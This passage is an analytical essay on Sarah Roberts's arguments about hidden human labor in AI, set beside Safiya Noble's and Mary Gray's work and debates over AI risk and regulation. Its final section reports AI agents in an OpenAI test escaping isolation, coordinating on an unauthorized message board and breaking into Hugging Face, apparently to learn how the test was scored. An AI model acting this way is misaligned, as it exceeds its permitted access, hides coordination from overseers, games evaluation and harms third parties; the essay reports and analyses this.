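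The organizers tested the survey on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the $15 median may not apply to data workers in general. Nobody has published a reliable count of the workforce that would allow a better sample. Like Roberts's interviews, the survey is better evidence of how the work is organized than of how common each problem is.

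It also suggests that poor conditions can make chatbots less accurate. One worker described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task. Another, Andrew Lauzon, said managers told raters who did not know an answer to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, because proper research took too long. If that happens often, a company may be paying people for judgments that come from the model they are supposed to be rating.

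### Do better-paid experts change the argument?

In July 2025, Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human labor, published an essay titled "Sweatshop data is over". As Perrigo summarizes it in TIME, the essay argues that early AI systems needed huge numbers of simple labels, such as which pictures showed cats, and companies bought them where labor was cheap. Newer models can already recognize such things, and improving them further requires highly skilled specialists, who won't accept poverty wages.

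Perrigo agreed that the big money had moved to experts, but he did not agree that the low-paid work had gone. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that the traditional workforce was growing and that many of these workers were now checking whether existing AI models worked properly. "The funny thing is, it's the same workers," she said, meaning people who had earlier moderated posts and labeled data.

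The expert market is well documented. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI forecasting, relied on 47 specialists who earned an average of $140 an hour, more than nine times the median in the union's survey. *Xpertbench* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a platform with about 3,000 experts who produce training data and tests. None of this contradicts Miceli, because a company can hire a few thousand specialists without dismissing its cheaper workers.

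A degree doesn't guarantee expert pay either. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited specialists in biology and then given nearly everyone the same tasks, whatever their qualifications. Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied how five firms that sell expert data, and their chief executives, talk about the future in posts and podcasts. Dangol told Rutgers University that the firms' vision of expert work "looks precarious", much like lower-paid gig work. This is evidence about the firms' plans, but it doesn't show what experts earn.

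High pay does weaken one part of Roberts's argument, that hiding workers makes their labor look cheap. Companies have a reason to advertise experts, who add to a product's prestige. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, OpenAI reports that the professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and names Goldman Sachs and Boeing among their former employers. A rater paid $14 an hour adds no such prestige and is more likely to remain out of sight.

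Her more basic claim, that the system depends on people, still holds after the change. A chatbot that needs lawyers and biologists depends on human labor, just as one that needs cheap labels does. A different training method could weaken this claim. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, so a model can train on many problems without a person rating each attempt. Experts still design the problems and the checks, but an hour of that work can provide training on far more answers than an hour of ranking could.

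## Roberts and the debate over AI risk, compared with Noble and Gray

Roberts does not appear to have publicly taken a side in the debate over AI risk, which is about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and what to do about it. Some articles and podcasts about her can give the impression that she has, because they put someone else's comments on the subject next to hers.

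In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In Blueprint, Fung describes the statement just after quoting Roberts's worry that nobody seemed able to "reasonably forestall any of this". But Roberts was talking about companies that release AI too early, and she doesn't mention extinction in any of her quotes in the article.

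The description of Speaking Out of Place's 2025 podcast *The Hidden Humans Behind Artificial Intelligence, and the Sociopathology of Elon Musk* refers to "a brand of tech rapture" among Silicon Valley executives. The host, David Palumbo-Liu, wrote this about Elon Musk and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, although it sounds like a jab at people who expect superintelligence to save or destroy the world.

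Roberts came closest to addressing the debate over AI risk when she told Blueprint that human beings get lost in "the focus on technology and the debates around technology". She did not say that participants in the debate about extinction had forgotten about workers, though her complaint would be fair if they had.

More recently, Roberts has talked about more immediate harms. In UCLA Newsroom's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control* (October 2026), the interviewer asked how AI would affect voters, and Roberts began with data centers. She said that opposition to these "electricity-sucking data center behemoths" united people who otherwise disagreed bitterly. She added that data centers hire very few people and that the public trusts neither the promises of jobs nor the technology itself.

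Her general argument about AI doesn't settle the question either. Losing control of AI would require very capable AI, so someone who thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do has a reason to doubt their warnings. But Roberts's doubts about moderation software concerned particular tasks, and she allowed that the software might improve. Her claim that companies are responsible for what their systems do would apply to a catastrophe at least as much as to a deleted video.

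### Friction before release

Roberts has said much more about regulation. In 2020 she complained that platforms were testing their moderation software on users. In 2023 she extended the complaint to generative AI, saying that "the entire world becomes the beta tester" for products that perhaps needed a longer trial. She wanted "friction", steps that slow a release enough for people to evaluate the product first.

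Roberts welcomed AI in cancer research and thought there could be a middle ground between stopping the technology and releasing it without guardrails. She was cautiously optimistic about the US government's efforts in 2023, but thought the European Union had been more assertive. To people who say that the EU gets regulation wrong, she replied that this may be true, but "they're trying."

Fung suggests the regulation of medicines as a model for this friction. A drugmaker must show the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can refuse. Technology companies usually release a product first and leave others to prove harm. Fung's comparison fits what Roberts told UCLA Newsroom about protecting children on social media. She said that much of that work in the United States had come only after the harm, through civil suits against companies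 such as Meta and Alphabet.

The model is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a drug. A drug has a stated use that a trial can test, while people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes and the developer may replace its underlying AI model within months. Regulators would have to choose which dangers to test for, and people who agree on the need for friction could disagree widely about that choice.

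Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a partly similar proposal in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlined would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

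Roberts and Amodei both want more time and more scrutiny, but Roberts wants the delay before a product reaches the public, while Amodei wants it before a company uses a model in its own research. An evaluator checking whether AI development might get out of control may have no reason to look at invented references or at what the company pays its raters.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Someone who shares Roberts's view of corporate managers might suspect the same thing for different reasons. A waiting period would at least slow Anthropic's own work, but Anthropic could probably afford audits more easily than a smaller competitor could.

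### What Noble and Gray think is hidden

Roberts has worked closely with Safiya Noble, including on a 2017 article, "Out of the Black Box". Both reject the idea that technology is neutral, but Roberts started from interviews with workers, while Noble started from search results, where she found hidden racism and sexism.

Noble described her method in late 2025 on My Robot Teacher, a podcast hosted by two California State University professors. Around 2011 she took the racial and ethnic categories from the US census, combined them with words such as "girls" and "men", and searched for each combination. Searching for "white girls" brought up dresses. When she searched for "black girls", about 80% of the first page was pornography, although she had typed nothing about sex. This became the basis of her 2018 book, *Algorithms of Oppression*.

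Noble argues that advertisers are a search engine's real customers, so the company makes sure that it represents a firm like Procter & Gamble fairly but doesn't think to check how it represents black girls. She also connects the search results to an old stereotype of black women as hypersexual, which slaveholders had found useful. After the transatlantic slave trade was outlawed, they depended on enslaved women having children, and the stereotype helped make this seem normal.

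Noble says that if she could rewrite the book, she would state more clearly that nobody can "de-bias" technology. Every system favors something, so she would rather ask "what are we biased toward". She wants technology companies to hire people with graduate degrees in fields such as ethnic studies and gender studies, who would test products differently. She has also proposed a public search engine organized by librarians.

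The anthropologist Mary Gray's research is closer to Roberts's. AOIR's *Accepted Statements* (2026) lists her at Microsoft Research and Indiana University, so she criticizes the industry while working for one of its largest companies. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who did small tasks through online platforms. They call this ghost work, meaning on-demand human work that users think software does.

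One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. Uber requires him to take a selfie, which its software can't match to the photo on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. If she says yes, he can start driving, and neither he nor his passenger learns that she was involved.

Gray and Suri argue that such tasks will keep appearing, which they call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Once software can do one job, companies try to automate something harder. The software then fails in new ways, and people have to do what it can't until engineers improve it. The people who test Meta's moderation AI and those who rank chatbots' answers fit this pattern. But neither the paradox nor Roberts's forecast of a hybrid is a prediction of how much human work will be left.

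A hypothetical search engine shows how the three critics differ. If it ran without human labor but returned pornography for "black girls", Noble's criticism would apply but Gray's would not. If it returned fair results because thousands of underpaid people corrected them by hand, Gray would have the stronger complaint. In both cases, Roberts would ask who wrote the rules and who is responsible for the results, so her criticism overlaps with both of theirs.

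Noble has since addressed chatbots. One of the podcast's hosts, the mathematician Taiyo Inoue, asked whether her criticism still applied to large language models. People sometimes describe these models as grown rather than built, because developers set up the training but do not choose each behavior it produces. Noble disliked the metaphor because growth sounds natural and healthy. She pointed out that search engineers had not known exactly how their algorithm worked either, and that companies had decided to take copyrighted material for training.

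That answers the question of responsibility well, since a company that does not understand its product can still decide whether to sell it. It does less to address the worry that developers may not be able to predict or control the systems they have trained.

Noble has also talked about nuclear weapons. When Inoue cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, as an example of what AI can achieve, Noble conceded that there might be good applications but asked how they would lead to healthcare for everyone. She compared such projects to the Manhattan Project, where she said scientists did incredible work, took no responsibility for turning it to the public good and left everyone to worry about the bomb. People who warn of an AI catastrophe use the same history, but Noble uses it to ask who benefits from the science and who is responsible for it.

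Some of her evidence on AI does not hold up. She cited a study according to which a single prompt uses eight glasses of water. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used about a quarter of a milliliter, which is thousands of times less. Google's figure leaves out the water used to generate electricity, but that cannot account for the gap. Her complaints about pollution near particular data centers don't depend on the eight-glass figure.

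### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

Unlike Roberts, other critics have argued that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm that AI systems and their makers already do. When the extinction statement came out, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from harms such as exploited labor, stolen data and climate damage.

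Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that it would be as reckless to care only about present harms as to ignore them. His answer shows that one person can care about both present and future harms, but not that a legislature with limited time will act on both.

The argument continued in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2026). They criticize Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. The episode notes call this part of a "descent into doomerism". The charge of self-serving hype is harder to apply to Sanders, because he has no AI company to promote.

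Executives have also used the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Either position can apparently suit a company, depending on what it sells and which rules it wants to avoid, so it is hard to judge a warning by whom it helps.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Baker's claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants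 worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But reading a few headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage. People answering a survey can also say they are very worried about everything, while a regulator with ten investigators has to choose which problems to investigate.

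Governments' actions after the warnings of 2023 are more relevant to Baker's claim about regulators, and they are mixed evidence for it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, required safety testing of powerful models and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both the testing requirement and the provisions on those other problems. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered extreme dangers, and only one covered harms to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle those harms.

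Funders also continued to support work on AI's present harms. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants in 2023 to groups that do this work, including DAIR, and ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for it that November. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings about extinction. But ChatGPT had made the subject more popular, so searches and grants might have grown even faster without those warnings.

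On this evidence, the distraction argument is probably wrong about public opinion and unproven about governments. Most of the evidence also comes from a calmer time. In September 2026, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) introduced a discussion among five researchers by saying that news about AI safety had set off "a new wave of political and societal fear". Such fear could take up more of lawmakers' time than a one-sentence statement did.

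The underlying disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Time a legislature spends on the danger is wasted if it is negligible, but may be worth some loss of attention elsewhere if it is serious. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that companies present AGI, or AI that can match humans at most tasks, as the next big step "with little proof, beyond speculation". That objection has weakened as AI models have improved.

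### The break-in at Hugging Face

Roberts's argument can be applied to an event from July 2026, though this application is not hers. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

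In her research on content moderation, Roberts found people doing work that the public credited to software. AI agents, by contrast, coordinated the attack at Hugging Face, and on METR's account no one had told them to do it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks AI autonomy is only a story companies tell. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack even if, as a skeptic could argue, the agents had no real motives and were repeating behavior that training had rewarded.

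Roberts's claim about responsibility is much stronger. People at OpenAI decided to run the test, designed the isolation that failed and chose how to score the agents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", which makes it sound like news about AI in general rather than a result of the company's own choices, as the state alleges.

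A company can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, just as an owner can be liable when a dog bites without being told to. But the agents' autonomy could help OpenAI's defense, because the less predictable they were, the easier it is to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The AI-risk debate might help the state answer that argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and a company whose leader has warned about dangerous AI will have trouble arguing that an incident like this was unforeseeable.

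The case also shows a gap in the kind of friction Roberts proposed. The agents attacked during a test, so a rule that applied only before public release would not have stopped them. Evaluators inside the company, as in Amodei's plan, would have had a better chance.

It also complicates her worry, from the 2020 interview with O'Neill, that an algorithm cannot contact a journalist. The agents did not report themselves, but they had written messages to one another, and METR was able to describe how they had worked together. Outsiders could learn more from such records than from a moderator's memory of a shift, if the company keeps the records and lets someone independent read them.
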